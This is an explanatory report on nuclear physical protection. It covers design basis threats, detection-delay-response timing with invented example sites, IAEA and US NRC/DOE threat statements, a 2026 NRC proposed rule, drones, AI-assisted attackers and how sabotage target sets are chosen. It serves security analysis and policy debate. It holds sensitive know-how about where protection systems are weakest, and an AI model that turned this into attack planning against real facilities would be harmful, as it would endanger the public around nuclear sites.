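# Design basis threat and adversary path analysis in nuclear physical protection

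## How nuclear sites are protected: detection, delay and response

Physical protection is the branch of nuclear security that deals with people who might steal nuclear material or attack the places that hold it. A site's physical protection system consists of the people, procedures and equipment that detect, delay and stop them. It includes fences, cameras, armed guards and rules, such as one that nobody enters a vault alone. Designers build the system to defend against an attacker that the government has described in advance, called the design basis threat (DBT). Analysts then estimate whether the guards would learn of that attacker early enough to step in.

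Much of the shared vocabulary comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and publishes security guidance for its member states.

### Theft and sabotage

In its 2018 guide, *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, the IAEA names two main risks. The first is theft of nuclear material, which somebody could use to make a bomb. The second is sabotage, which means damaging a facility or material so that radiation escapes.

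A thief wants plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with at least 20% of the isotope uranium-235. Two kilograms of unirradiated plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing five kilograms of uranium-235, is enough to put a site in the IAEA's most strictly protected category. A saboteur is more interested in reactors and spent fuel, because both hold large amounts of radioactive material. The fuel keeps producing heat, so damage to the cooling equipment can be enough to cause a release.

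The main concern about nuclear fuel can change from theft to sabotage as the fuel is used. Fresh highly enriched fuel is a serious theft concern but a very minor sabotage concern, because it gives off little radiation. After time in a reactor, it becomes dangerous to carry and a much better target for sabotage. The IAEA lets states relax theft protection somewhat for very radioactive fuel, but warns them to think carefully first because some attackers have been willing to risk death.

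### One intruder against the clock

The site and times in this example are invented. A single intruder, with no help from inside, wants to wreck a piece of equipment in a locked room of a locked building.

| Intruder's step | Time it takes | Clock at the end | Time left before the damage is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the fence | 0:30 | 0:30 | 7:30 |
| Cross open ground | 1:00 | 1:30 | 6:30 |
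| Force the building's outer door | 2:00 | 3:30 | 4:30 |
| Force the door of the room | 3:00 | 6:30 | 1:30 |
| Damage the equipment | 1:30 | 8:00 | 0:00 |

A sensor just inside the fence goes off at 0:30 and sends a signal to the central alarm station, where operators watch the site's alarms and cameras. Wind, rain and animals also set off sensors, so someone must look at a camera picture or send a guard to decide whether the alarm has a real cause. An alarm counts as detection only after this step, which is called assessment.

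The IAEA's 2021 handbook on designing physical protection systems defines the probability of detection as the probability of sensing multiplied by the probability of assessment. Suppose a fence sensor fires on 90% of crossings and operators correctly identify 80% of those alarms as real. The system then detects 72% of intruders, and improving the sensor alone cannot raise that figure above 80%.

The intruder keeps moving while the operator checks the alarm. Delay is the time that barriers and distance add to the intruder's task. An intruder can eventually get through any barrier, so barriers are meant to slow the intruder down while the guards travel.

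Response is the guards' part. Suppose they need five minutes from the alarm, assessment included, to get enough people into position. After a fence alarm at 0:30 they are there at 5:30, when the intruder is still working on the door of the room. They have interrupted the attack with two and a half minutes to spare. They still have to win the confrontation, which the field calls neutralization. Analysts give the two outcomes separate probabilities, P(I) for interruption and P(N) for neutralization once the guards have arrived, and multiply them to get system effectiveness, P(E). (The IAEA distinguishes guards, who may only control access and watch alarms, from an armed response force, which may come from off the site. "Guards" will do for both here.)

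Suppose the fence sensor misses the intrusion. A second sensor, inside the outer door, goes off when the door gives way at 3:30. The guards arrive at 8:30, half a minute after the equipment is wrecked. The fence is therefore this path's critical detection point, the last point at which detection gives the guards enough time to arrive before the equipment is wrecked.

In the second case, the outer door held the intruder for two minutes, but this didn't help the guards because nobody knew yet that there was an intruder. If the site changes only the sensor's position, so that it goes off when the intruder starts on the door at 1:30, the guards arrive at 6:30 with ninety seconds to spare.

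Suppose the site instead replaced its fence with a wall that takes ten minutes to climb. If attackers still reach the first sensor only after climbing the wall, the attack takes seventeen and a half minutes, but the guards have the same seven and a half minutes to respond. The IAEA states in the 2018 guide that delay before detection is "of no value" to the system's effectiveness. An outer wall may still be worth having to discourage people or weaken an attack from a distance.

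Guards can let a thief reach the material and still prevent the theft by stopping the material from leaving the site, a strategy called containment. Sabotage succeeds as soon as the damage is complete, so guards have to keep a saboteur from reaching the target, or at least from finishing the job there.

Comparing the time an attacker needs with the time guards need to respond works less well for insiders. An employee with authorized access might take small amounts of material over days or weeks, with long gaps in between, so the guards would have no single continuous theft to interrupt. The IAEA treats this as a different problem, in which theft is detected partly through records of where the material is and how much there should be.

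### Layers

Sites put several layers of protection around each target so that they don't depend on one sensor. This approach, usually called defense in depth, forces an attacker to get past several measures in sequence, ideally by a different method each time. The layers form nested areas, with a fenced area on the outside, a more strictly controlled area within it, and the most important rooms at the center. The IAEA also asks for independent backups within each function. For example, people should still be able to detect an intruder if a camera fails, and a barrier that might fall quickly should have a different type of barrier behind it.

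Counting layers can mislead, though. The hypothetical site has two alarms on the intruder's path, but only the first goes off early enough for responders to stop the intruder. In the 2021 handbook, the IAEA uses a similar example and concludes that a site with only one layer that detects intruders in time does not have defense in depth, even if there are other layers between that one and the target.

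Layers also need to be balanced, so that an attacker meets comparably effective protection on every approach. A vault door is of little use if the wall around it is thin, or if the next door opens into the same room and has no alarm.

### Prescribed equipment or measured performance

A government can require this protection in two ways. Under a prescriptive approach, it lists the measures a site must have, such as a fence of a given height, walls of a given thickness and backup power for the alarms. Inspectors then check that each measure is in place. Under a performance-based approach, the government describes the attacker and the result the site's system must achieve, and the operator has to show that the system achieves that result against that attacker.

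The prescriptive approach is simple to apply and easy to inspect, and the government doesn't have to share sensitive threat information with operators. The IAEA thinks it suits cases where both the threat and the possible consequences are low. But a site can comply with every item and still be easy to attack. In its 2025 guidance on evaluating physical protection, the IAEA accepts that checking prescribed measures is a good way to establish compliance but a limited way to establish effectiveness. The invented site would probably pass a checklist that asked for a fence, a perimeter sensor, an alarmed door and a guard force, even though its door alarm comes half a minute too late.

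A performance-based approach would reveal the problem and let the operator choose how to fix it. One site might add delay inside the building, and another might station its guards closer. This approach requires the operator to have the expertise to analyze and test the system, and the regulator to know enough to tell good analysis from bad. It also shifts responsibility toward the operator. If the state prescribes every measure, the state is responsible for whether those measures are enough, and the operator is responsible only for keeping them working.

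Many rules combine performance requirements with checklists. A state might require sites to show that they can protect its most dangerous material against a DBT, and use a checklist for the rest. Where both apply to one site, the IAEA advises evaluators to fix any checklist failures before testing performance, since an exercise at a site with missing equipment won't produce reliable results.

### State, regulator and operator

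The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) sets out who does what. The state assigns the roles and is responsible for the threat assessment. Its intelligence services, police, armed forces and nuclear regulator pool what they know about possible attackers, and a designated authority turns the result into a DBT. The regulator sets the requirements, gives the DBT to the operators who need it, and inspects. The operator, the company or body that operates the site, designs, runs and tests the protection system.

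Some attackers will be more capable than the design basis threat. Defending against them is mainly the state's job, although the operator may have to help. The state also decides how well the physical protection system must perform, because it has to accept the remaining risk.

The United States has two parallel arrangements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear plants and is separate from the companies that run them. The NRC's *Threat Assessment*, a public web page last updated in March 2020, describes two DBTs, one for sabotage and one for theft of material usable in a weapon. Nuclear power plants and selected fuel facilities must defend against them. The NRC keeps most of the underlying analysis secret.

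The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the sites that build and maintain nuclear weapons. Contractors run the sites day to day, and DOE oversees them through its National Nuclear Security Administration. DOE also defines the threat its sites must protect against and sets their security requirements. The division between state, regulator and operator is therefore less clear here, because one department owns the material, writes the rules and checks on the contractors. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which protesters broke into in 2012, is a DOE site.

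The IAEA treats nuclear security as a national responsibility and has no power to impose protection measures on states. Its guidance is not binding, though many states have written it into their own regulations. States that have joined the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material do have legal obligations. A 2005 amendment, in force since May 2016, extended those obligations from international transport to material and facilities within a country's borders.

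### Attackers choose, accidents don't

Nuclear plants need a separate method for security, in addition to their thick walls, backup equipment and long tradition of safety analysis, because an attacker chooses where and when to strike.

Analysts judge a protection system by its weakest path because they assume that an attacker has studied the site and will choose that path. Suppose a site has ten ways in, nine of them well protected and one poorly protected. A random event would come by the poorly protected route one time in ten, but an attacker who has studied the site would take it every time. The average protection across the ten routes therefore matters a good deal for accidents but hardly at all for attacks. The assumption is cautious, since real attackers may know less about the site, but a site that relies on their ignorance will not know when they have learned of the weak route.

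Backup equipment that protects against random failures may not protect against sabotage. If a reactor has two cooling pumps that each fail one time in a hundred when needed, and the failures are independent, both will fail together one time in ten thousand. But if the pumps are in the same room, an attacker who reaches it can wreck both. The IAEA notes in the 2021 handbook that duplicating equipment without separating it may help safety and do nothing for security, while separating it forces a saboteur to spend more time and preparation. Safety engineers also worry about shared rooms because an earthquake or fire can disable both pumps, but an attacker can target a room specifically because both pumps are there.

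Attacks on nuclear sites are rare and deliberate, so their frequency is harder to estimate from past records than a pump's failure rate. The IAEA considers the probability of an attack very difficult to quantify, and suggests that planners may simply assume one will happen and ask what follows. The result is a conditional risk. A site can use it to compare two designs against the same attacker, but a government cannot use it to estimate how likely an attack is.

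Visible guards and bright lights may well deter people, but nobody can measure how many, so analysts mostly leave deterrence out of the calculation. According to the IAEA, a site with no record of attacks can't take that as proof that its defenses deterred anyone.

### The order of work

Analysts have to define the threat early because a barrier's delay time depends on the attacker. A door that holds for ten minutes against one set of tools may hold for one minute against another. Analysts also identify the targets, which are where the adversary's paths end. Then they collect data on how often each sensor detects an intruder, how long each barrier lasts and how quickly the guards arrive.

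Evaluators can score each route to each target to find the weakest. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, developed EASI, an early method for scoring a single route, in the 1970s. Testing comes last and can include force-on-force exercises, in which a trained team plays the attackers against the site's guards. Calculations and simulations can miss practical problems that appear only when people carry out the plan. If the system falls short of the requirement, the designers change it and the evaluators repeat the analysis.

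## Setting the design basis threat

Officials write a design basis threat by condensing a large and uncertain body of intelligence into a short description of an attacker that an engineer can plan against. The IAEA's 2021 guide describes the process step by step. Governments can depart from it, and they keep most of their results secret.

### From intelligence to an attacker

The government first collects information on the motives, past actions and capabilities of people who might attack nuclear sites. This comes from intelligence services, police, customs officers, Interpol and the operators, and attacks on other critical infrastructure can also serve as a guide. The IAEA also wants analysts to consider capabilities that an adversary could credibly have but has never shown, because a system built only for known threats may not work against later ones.

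Analysts then decide how much to trust each piece of information, judging separately whether the source is honest and whether the source knows enough about the technical matter to be right. They assess each adversary on twenty attributes, including the number of people, their weapons and tools, money, willingness to die and chance of recruiting an insider. Some entries stay blank for lack of data. The finished assessment describes attackers but not particular attacks, which operators work out later for their own sites.

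Officials next decide which of these adversaries matter. They list the targets where an attack could have unacceptable radiological consequences, then drop any adversary who couldn't carry out such an attack, or who has neither the motive nor the intention. The IAEA warns against dropping adversaries because a site's existing security would defeat them, since the DBT would then no longer require that security and the operator might remove it. The agency also advises caution about dropping a highly capable group just because it seems uninterested in nuclear sites. It recommends recording the reason for every exclusion so that officials can reconsider it when new information arrives.

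Officials sort the remaining adversaries into types and write one description for each type. The IAEA asks that each description combine attributes that could realistically occur in one adversary. Suppose officials have found an armed gang of eight with no technical training, and two former plant engineers who own no weapons. Combining the most dangerous attributes of both groups would produce eight armed engineers, a threat that officials have no reason to expect. But they still have to judge whether the gang might recruit the two engineers.

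After assessing the evidence, officials adjust the description of the attacker for policy reasons. They may assume a stronger attacker because the intelligence is thin, or so that the site's defenses remain adequate as threats grow. They may assume a weaker one after comparing the cost of protection with the benefits of the facility and with how the country protects other dangerous materials, such as explosives and chemicals. The IAEA acknowledges that cost–benefit considerations might lower the assumed capabilities. A DBT is therefore partly an estimate of the threat and partly a decision about how much protection a country is willing to pay for.

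The description then has to fit the site. For example, a plant on a river may need to consider boats, and one in a region with an active armed group may need to consider that group. Other agencies and the affected operators comment on the draft, but one authority makes the final decision and is accountable for it.

The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat every 12 to 18 months, and sooner after an attack anywhere that changes officials' view of it or after a change at the facilities. NRC staff write up their own review every 12 months. Some changes come too fast for a full review, so a government can also define several alert levels in advance, with extra measures that sites must take at each level.

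### What the document contains

The IAEA's guide ends with a model DBT, a form for officials to fill in. It has one column for armed attackers and another for unarmed ones.

| Part of the form | What officials enter |
|---|---|
| Action | Theft, sabotage or both, with an optional threshold for the amount stolen or the radiological consequences |
| Common attributes | Number of attackers; high or low funding; stealth, force or both; planning skills; whether an insider is active or passive, and violent or not |
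| Physical attributes | Willingness to kill and to die; approach by air, road, rail, water or underground; weapons, explosives and tools; technical skills |
| Cyber attributes | Software and hardware; expertise; ability to tamper with the supply chain; persistence |

Most entries in a design basis threat are used in later calculations. The number of attackers affects how many guards a site needs, and the attackers' tools determine how long a door delays them. "Planning skills" are harder to quantify, but they matter a good deal if the attackers can stage a diversion on the other side of the site.

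For less dangerous material, a government can write a representative threat statement instead. Officials follow a similar but less rigorous procedure, often involving fewer organizations, and they don't tailor the result to a particular site. The regulator then uses the statement to write prescriptive requirements. A government might use this approach to protect strong radioactive sources, such as those used in industry and medicine.

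The IAEA says states should consider a full DBT for theft of the most strictly protected category of nuclear material and for sabotage that could have severe radiological consequences. A lower-consequence site may also need one if someone is known to want to attack it, if a very capable group's intentions are unclear, or if the intelligence is too poor to rule much out. For a new site, the state may also assume a stronger attacker than current intelligence supports, because adding walls and sensors to a finished building can be expensive.

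### The American threat statements

The NRC publishes an outline of its two DBTs in section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The DBT for sabotage describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and who know what to damage. They may attack as one group or as several through different entrances, with automatic weapons, explosives, land and water vehicles, and help from insiders. This DBT also includes bombs in land vehicles or boats, an internal threat, and cyberattacks. The DBT for theft or diversion of weapons-usable material describes much the same attackers but leaves out the vehicle bombs. The NRC withholds the number of attackers and the size of the bombs from the public.

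The idea of a design basis threat goes back to the 1970s. In *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, Kirkham and Kuperman (2013) trace it to reactor safety, where engineers designed plants to survive a specified "design basis accident". Their working paper for the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas at Austin critically surveys the American threat statements, using press reports and government audits for details the agencies don't publish.

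The NRC has changed its design basis threat in response to events more than once. In February 1993 a man drove a car through a gate at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and into its turbine building. Less than three weeks later, terrorists set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center in New York. The NRC added a vehicle bomb to the sabotage threat the following year.

According to Kirkham and Kuperman, the NRC assumed until 2001 that there would be three attackers, with one insider who gave them information but took no part in the attack. The number was low because intelligence agencies expected to discover any larger conspiracy before it could act. The September 11 attacks, carried out by nineteen hijackers, showed that a larger conspiracy might go undetected. The NRC strengthened its requirements and wrote the new DBT into its regulations in 2007. The new number of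 attackers is secret, but one press report put it at less than double the old figure and another at five or six.

Critics thought this was far too few, and some wanted the NRC to assume a squad of at least 12 to 14. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, answered that September 11 was four separate attacks by small teams, not one attack by nineteen people. That is a fair description of the attacks, but a DBT has to cover what attackers could do, and an organization that can send four teams to four targets in one morning can presumably send them all to one.

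The Department of Energy (DOE) changed its DBT more often, revising it four times between 2003 and 2008 and renaming it the Graded Security Protection policy in the last revision. Kirkham and Kuperman write that little had changed conceptually, but the new policy reportedly assumed a smaller and less capable attacker at sites holding weapons-usable material. DOE set no deadline for carrying it out, and sites still had to defend against the 2003 threat while they planned for the 2008 one. A site needs years to build a new vault or hire and train more guards, so with frequent revisions the requirement may change before the work is done.

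The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, attributed the 2008 change to several sites that couldn't meet the earlier threat and didn't want to spend the money to do so. POGO also objected that DOE could now set higher or lower standards at different sites, even when they held the same kind of material.

### Attackers beyond the design basis

Because the state is mainly responsible for defending against attackers stronger than the DBT, it has to define where the operator's responsibility ends. The IAEA also asks the state for a contingency plan that complements the operator's.

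Since 1967, American regulations have not required a nuclear plant to protect itself against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". Lawyers call this the "enemy of the state" rule. The original worry was that Cuba might attack plants in Florida.

The NRC leaves hijacked airliners out of the DBT because only missiles or fighter aircraft could stop them, and private guards can't have either. It relies on the military and the aviation authorities to stop them, and it requires plants to be ready to limit the effects of large fires and explosions from any cause. It has also required designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large aircraft. Kirkham and Kuperman find this inconsistent. They argue that a threat credible enough to change the design of future plants belongs in the DBT for existing ones. The NRC describes the design requirement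 as an extra margin of safety. It is also far cheaper to thicken a wall in a design than around a running reactor. That is a reason to treat new and existing plants differently, but it doesn't affect how credible the threat is.

Making the government responsible for stopping stronger attackers only helps if its forces can arrive in time. POGO, using DOE timelines, told Congress in 2006 that a police tactical team would need one and a half to two hours to arrive and fully engage attackers at a site. That would be much too late to stop a sabotage attack that takes minutes. Kirkham and Kuperman conclude that the government often doesn't provide the additional protection that this division of responsibility assumes. They propose describing the whole credible threat in one document and explicitly dividing it between the operator and the government, so that nobody mistakes the operator's share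 for the whole threat.

### Setting aside the chance of an attack

Security analysts often write risk as a product of three terms:

risk = P(attack) × (1 − P(E)) × consequence

P(attack) is the chance of an attack in a given period, usually a year. P(E) is system effectiveness, so 1 − P(E) is the chance that an attack succeeds. The consequence is the harm a successful attack would do.

At a hypothetical site, P(E) is 0.8 and a successful attack would cause $10 billion of damage. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 per year, the risk is 0.01 × (1 − 0.8) × $10 billion, or $20 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 per year, the risk is $20,000 a year. The calculated risk differs by a factor of a thousand, even though the guards, fences and target are the same.

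Experts on nuclear terrorism disagree by more than that. Kirkham and Kuperman cite two estimates. The political scientist John Mueller put the chance that a terrorist group would acquire a nuclear weapon at well under one in a million. Graham Allison of Harvard gave even odds in 2008 of a nuclear terrorist attack on American soil within a decade. The estimates are for different events, but that difference can't plausibly explain so large a gap.

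Analysts who use a DBT avoid this argument by assuming that an attack happens, which sets P(attack) to 1. At the hypothetical site, the expected damage is $2 billion per attack. An upgrade that raises P(E) from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts that to $1 billion. It would also halve the yearly risk, whatever the true chance of an attack, provided the upgrade doesn't change that chance.

A government still needs P(attack) to decide how to divide money among sites. That probability also depends on what the defenders do. Critics who favor game theory, the mathematics of decisions by opponents who react to each other, mainly object that the DBT approach treats the probability as fixed, when better protection at one site may send the attacker to another.

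Suppose an attacker can choose between a reactor and a store of nuclear material, both invented:

| Target | Damage if the attack succeeds | P(E) | Expected damage per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | $10 billion | 0.95 | $0.5 billion |
| Store | $4 billion | 0.75 | $1 billion |

An attacker who knows these figures and wants to do the most damage will choose the store, so spending more on the reactor would achieve nothing. Raising P(E) at the store to 0.875 lowers its expected damage to $0.5 billion, matching the reactor's, and after that it makes sense to improve both together. A government that always gave priority to the target with the worst consequences would have spent the money on the reactor.

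The arithmetic is sound, but a real government doesn't have the figures. Kirkham and Kuperman point out that it would have to know how much a particular group values each kind of damage, which depends on the group's beliefs and politics. The attacker doesn't have the figures either. According to the 9/11 Commission, Al Qaeda considered crashing an airliner into a nuclear plant but gave up the idea partly because the plotters wrongly believed that the airspace around nuclear plants was restricted and that the aircraft would be shot down. A model that assumed perfect information would not have predicted this decision. Applying the method fully would also require one authority to weigh nuclear sites against every other target in the country and control the budgets for all of them.

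The National Research Council's 2011 report *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons Complex* concluded that more quantitative risk assessment was not the way to balance security against cost at DOE's weapons sites. The report found no comprehensive basis for listing the strategies a creative attacker might use or for assigning them probabilities. It did say that more structured approaches to risk could help DOE understand its weaknesses and spend money better.

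Kirkham and Kuperman go further, arguing that every American site where an attack could be catastrophic should have the same DBT, whether the site holds weapons, weapons-usable material or a power reactor. They argue that the government can't reliably say which site terrorists prefer, or whether sabotaging a reactor would on average do more harm than stealing material that the thieves may never manage to turn into a bomb. Without that knowledge, it has no good reason to assume a weaker attacker at one site than at another.

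This is a good argument against fine distinctions but a weaker one for treating all dangerous sites alike, since a government that can't rank its sites can't show that they are equal either. A fixed standard also still depends on an estimate of P(attack). When officials leave a group out of the DBT because it seems unlikely to attack, they in effect set its probability of attack to zero for the operator's purposes. Everyone who uses the DBT then relies on the rough estimate officials made when they wrote it.

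### Does cost shape the threat?

The IAEA's procedure accepts cost as a reason to assume a weaker attacker. But in the United States, a federal appeals court held in 1987 that the NRC may not consider economic costs when it decides what adequate protection of the public requires. Critics say the NRC considers them anyway and hides this by describing a weaker attacker.

Kirkham and Kuperman's best-known evidence concerns the revision after September 11. The NRC's intelligence staff proposed a list of weapons that plants should be able to withstand. The final version left out two of them, rocket-propelled grenades and 50-caliber sniper rifles, after the industry commented. The NRC also reduced the size of the vehicle bomb, after the industry had argued that defending against the larger one would not be "reasonable or practical". They take both changes from a 2006 report by the Government Accountability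 Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The industry said that removing the grenades from the design basis threat made no difference, because a reactor's containment building would withstand them. Kirkham and Kuperman reply that attackers might use the grenades to get into the plant rather than to break the containment. They also argue that if plants could already cope with the weapon, the NRC would have had no reason to remove it. This second reply is weaker, because a regulator might well delete a requirement that it thought added nothing.

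The NRC, DOE and the Department of Defense all start from the same national intelligence estimates, yet POGO reported that DOE assumed an attacking force three times the size of the NRC's and included the weapons that the NRC had dropped. Part of the gap could reflect what the sites hold, since a stolen nuclear weapon is worse than a damaged reactor. But some NRC licensees handle tons of highly enriched uranium, which DOE also guards at its own sites. In 2007 the GAO recommended that the NRC and DOE adopt a common DBT for sites with the most dangerous material.

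If the intelligence and the material are the same, something other than the threat must explain the difference. One plausible explanation is cost, since nuclear companies had spent more than $2 billion on security upgrades by 2010. Another is the law, which limits what private guards may carry and do. The public record doesn't show how much each contributed, but it gives good reason to doubt that the NRC's DBT describes the strongest credible group of terrorists. The NRC's argument about aircraft is consistent with that doubt, because it is based on what private guards can stop.

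Some countries can't afford to defend against such a group. Nuclear security specialists Sergiy Kondratov and Friedrich Steinhausler proposed in 2006 that states admit this and choose among three levels of DBT, with an international body setting the lowest. Kirkham and Kuperman object that attackers could use a published ranking to find where protection is weakest. Their own proposal is to make the risk as low as possible "in light of available resources", so cost still affects the decision, but the question becomes who pays.

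### The 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. On reactor security, it called for rules that "reduce unnecessary burdens" and are "responsive to credible risks". In June 2026 the NRC (2026) responded with a proposed rule on security and workers' fitness for duty.

The proposal would hardly change the assumed attacker. Section 73.1, which contains the two DBTs, would get only spelling changes, such as "cyberattacks" for "cyber attacks", and the definition of radiological sabotage would stay the same. The proposal would change what a power plant's defenses must achieve. They must currently prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, they would have to prevent any release of radioactive material that exceeds certain dose limits.

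The difference matters when attackers damage the core but the containment building holds in most of the radioactivity. That is a security failure under the present rule but could count as a success under the new one. The limits, which come from the NRC's regulations for licensing reactors, are 25 rem to a person at the edge of the exclusion area around the reactor over any two hours, and 25 rem to a person farther out during the whole passage of the radioactive cloud. The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and Americans receive an average of about 0.6 rem a year from all sources. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, about half of the core melted, but the dose to anyone at the site boundary was less than 0.1 rem.

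The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has long pressed for stricter nuclear security, criticized the proposal on this point. In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman, its director of nuclear power safety, said the proposal would accept disasters worse than Three Mile Island. He is right about what the new limits would allow, if disasters are measured by the radiation that reaches the public. The NRC wants a goal that fits any reactor design because some new reactors have no conventional core to damage. It says existing plants would meet the new goal by continuing to prevent core damage, but they could also choose to use the new flexibility. The NRC asked the public how the change would affect these plants' security programs, so it had evidently not settled that question.

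Under the proposal, each plant would also use the DBT for a new purpose, to look for "achievable target sets". A target set is the smallest combination of equipment, structures and operator actions whose loss would probably cause a release above the dose limits. It is achievable if the attacker in the DBT could disable all of it, nobody could fix the situation in time, and the release would then be irreversible. If a plant found none, without counting on guards, alarms or its operators' actions, it would be exempt from the rest of the main security regulation for power reactors, though rules on matters such as cybersecurity and access would still apply.

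Exempting a reactor from the requirement for armed guards is sensible if its design prevents even the strongest assumed attacker from causing a serious release when nobody intervenes, since armed guards would then add little protection against a release. But the exemption depends heavily on how the design basis threat (DBT) describes the attacker. If the DBT is somewhat too weak, an ordinary plant will have somewhat too few guards, who may still cope with a stronger attack, whereas an exempt plant could have no armed guards at all.

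Several other changes would loosen requirements on guarding:

- Plants would no longer need at least ten armed responders, and would work out their own minimum.
- A plant could rely partly or entirely on police or other armed responders from off the site. Relying on them entirely would need the Commission's approval in advance.
- Some storage sites for spent fuel in dry casks could switch to a simpler set of rules, under which they would no longer have to protect against the DBT.
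- Guards would take part in mock attacks less often.

UCS objects most strongly to the reliance on police, who have other duties, may arrive late and lack the training to fight a well-armed team. Under the proposal, however, the plant would still have to show that it could detect, assess, intercept and defeat the attacker in the DBT. A plant with long built-in delays might be able to do this with outside responders, but a plant that an attacker could disable in ten minutes could not, unless the police were already nearby.

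UCS thinks the purpose of the rule is to save reactor owners money. The NRC estimates savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, with nearly all of it going to industry. The NRC describes the changes as a shift from prescribed equipment to measured performance, and says that modern cameras, for instance, can make a fixed level of lighting unnecessary. The rule would also replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" throughout. The Commission decided in 2016 that the two mean the same in practice, and that it should not regulate security with a "zero risk" mentality.

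One part of the proposal would tighten security for a middle category of nuclear material whose protection rules date from 1979. It would require prompt detection of theft, along with other new measures. The category includes some high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, which many developers of small reactors want to use as fuel. HALEU contains between 5% and 20% uranium-235. UCS welcomed this part of the proposal.

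The public had until July 27, 2026 to comment on the proposed security rule. On October 28, Hale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that the NRC had finalized a different rule, on using government test data in license applications. Hale called it the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order, so the security rule was still a proposal in late October.

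### Drones and AI-assisted attackers

Responsibility for defending against drones is hard to assign to either the operator or the state. The NRC's published DBT mentions land and water vehicles but no aircraft. Airliners were left out on the argument that only a military could provide the means to stop them, but that argument is weaker for a small drone that anybody can buy. The IAEA lists drones as a possible means of attack from a distance, alongside missiles and directed-energy weapons, and its model form includes the air as a route of approach. A state that follows the IAEA guide therefore has to decide what kind of drone its operators must deal with, what it might carry, and who may lawfully bring it down. The NRC's 2026 proposal addresses drones mainly through reporting. Plants would tell the aviation authorities about suspicious "crewed/uncrewed aviation-related assets", where the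 current text refers to aircraft.

Artificial intelligence would fit into a DBT under the adversary capabilities it already lists. A group with help from a capable AI system might be rated higher for planning, technical skills or writing hostile software. The IAEA already asks officials to consider a "blended attack", in which people break into a site while somebody interferes with its computers. American plants have filed no notices under the NRC's rule for reporting cyberattacks, but this is not evidence that none have occurred, because the NRC says plants have used its general reporting rules instead.

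Using AI to plan an attack may change the calculations less than expected, because analysts already assume that the attacker has studied the site and will take its weakest path. The estimates would change if AI helped attackers get through a barrier faster or disable an alarm that they could not have disabled before. To include such a capability in the design basis threat, officials would need evidence of what people can do with the AI system that they can't do without it, not just evidence that it can answer questions about security.

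AI could also increase the number of groups able to attack. When setting a DBT, officials exclude adversaries who lack the skill to cause a serious release, and the IAEA says to reconsider those exclusions when new information affects the reasons for them. Easy access to expert advice through AI would be grounds for doing so. If the newly capable groups were no stronger than the attacker already in the DBT, the DBT and every site's P(E) would stay the same. The chance of an attack would still rise, but it is the only term in the risk formula that the method leaves out.

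## Choosing the targets and measuring detection, delay and response

A design basis threat describes the attackers, but analysts must also work out what those attackers could steal or damage at a particular site. They then measure how well the site would detect and delay the attackers and how quickly its guards would arrive, often with little data.

### What a thief would take

To identify theft targets, analysts list the site's nuclear material by type, quantity and location. For unirradiated plutonium, the IAEA's strictest category covers amounts of two kilograms or more, the second covers 500 grams to two kilograms, and the third covers 15 to 500 grams.

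American regulations include a formula for mixed material. Each gram of plutonium counts as 2.5 grams of uranium-235, and a total of 5,000 grams or more puts the site in the strictest category. A site with 3 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 1 kilogram of plutonium scores 5,500, so it needs the strictest protection even though neither amount would reach the threshold alone. Analysts also have to consider a thief who collects smaller amounts from several rooms.

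### What a saboteur would have to break

The IAEA's *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas* (2024) advises analysts to start by assuming that saboteurs succeed completely and nobody limits the damage. If the radioactive release still couldn't exceed the government's limit, they can stop the analysis there.

Otherwise they look for every way to cause such a release. A saboteur might disperse radioactive material directly, or might start something that resembles an accident, such as a loss of cooling, and disable the equipment that would normally deal with it. Safety engineers have worked out much of this logic using fault trees, diagrams that trace a bad outcome back to the combinations of failures that would cause it. Security analysts replace the accidental failures with deliberate damage and note the rooms where somebody could do it. They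 assume that the outside power supply has failed, because a site can't protect it.

Suppose a reactor has three cooling pumps in separate rooms, and any one of them can cool the reactor alone. An attacker has to disable all three to stop the cooling, so together they form a target set. If the site keeps the attacker out of one pump's room, it can lose the other two pumps without a release. It can therefore concentrate its best doors, sensors and guard positions on that room.

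Protecting only one of the three pumps works only if that pump can run without unprotected parts of the plant. If its power cable passes through a room that the attacker can enter, the site has to protect that room too. When the protected pump is out for repair, the attacker needs to disable only the other two, so the site has to protect one of them until the repair is finished.

Real plants have many overlapping target sets. In the IAEA's worked example, an attacker at a fictitious plant can cause a serious release by reaching any of these combinations of rooms:

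- rooms 2 and 8
- rooms 3, 5 and 9
- rooms 3, 6 and 9

The site has to protect at least one room in every combination. Protecting rooms 2 and 3 is enough, and so is protecting rooms 8 and 9. Six such solutions contain no unnecessary rooms, and the rooms in the solution that the site chooses become its vital areas. The IAEA recommends comparing the solutions on cost, ease of protection and effect on safety, since a door that stops a saboteur may also slow an operator in an emergency.

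At a nuclear power plant, the list of equipment needed for a safe shutdown has a few hundred entries. The main danger in choosing targets is overlooking a combination of failures. Accident analysts may have had no reason to consider two failures together if they would almost never coincide by chance, but an attacker can cause both. Drawings may also be out of date, so a team of safety, security and operations staff walks through the plant to check them.

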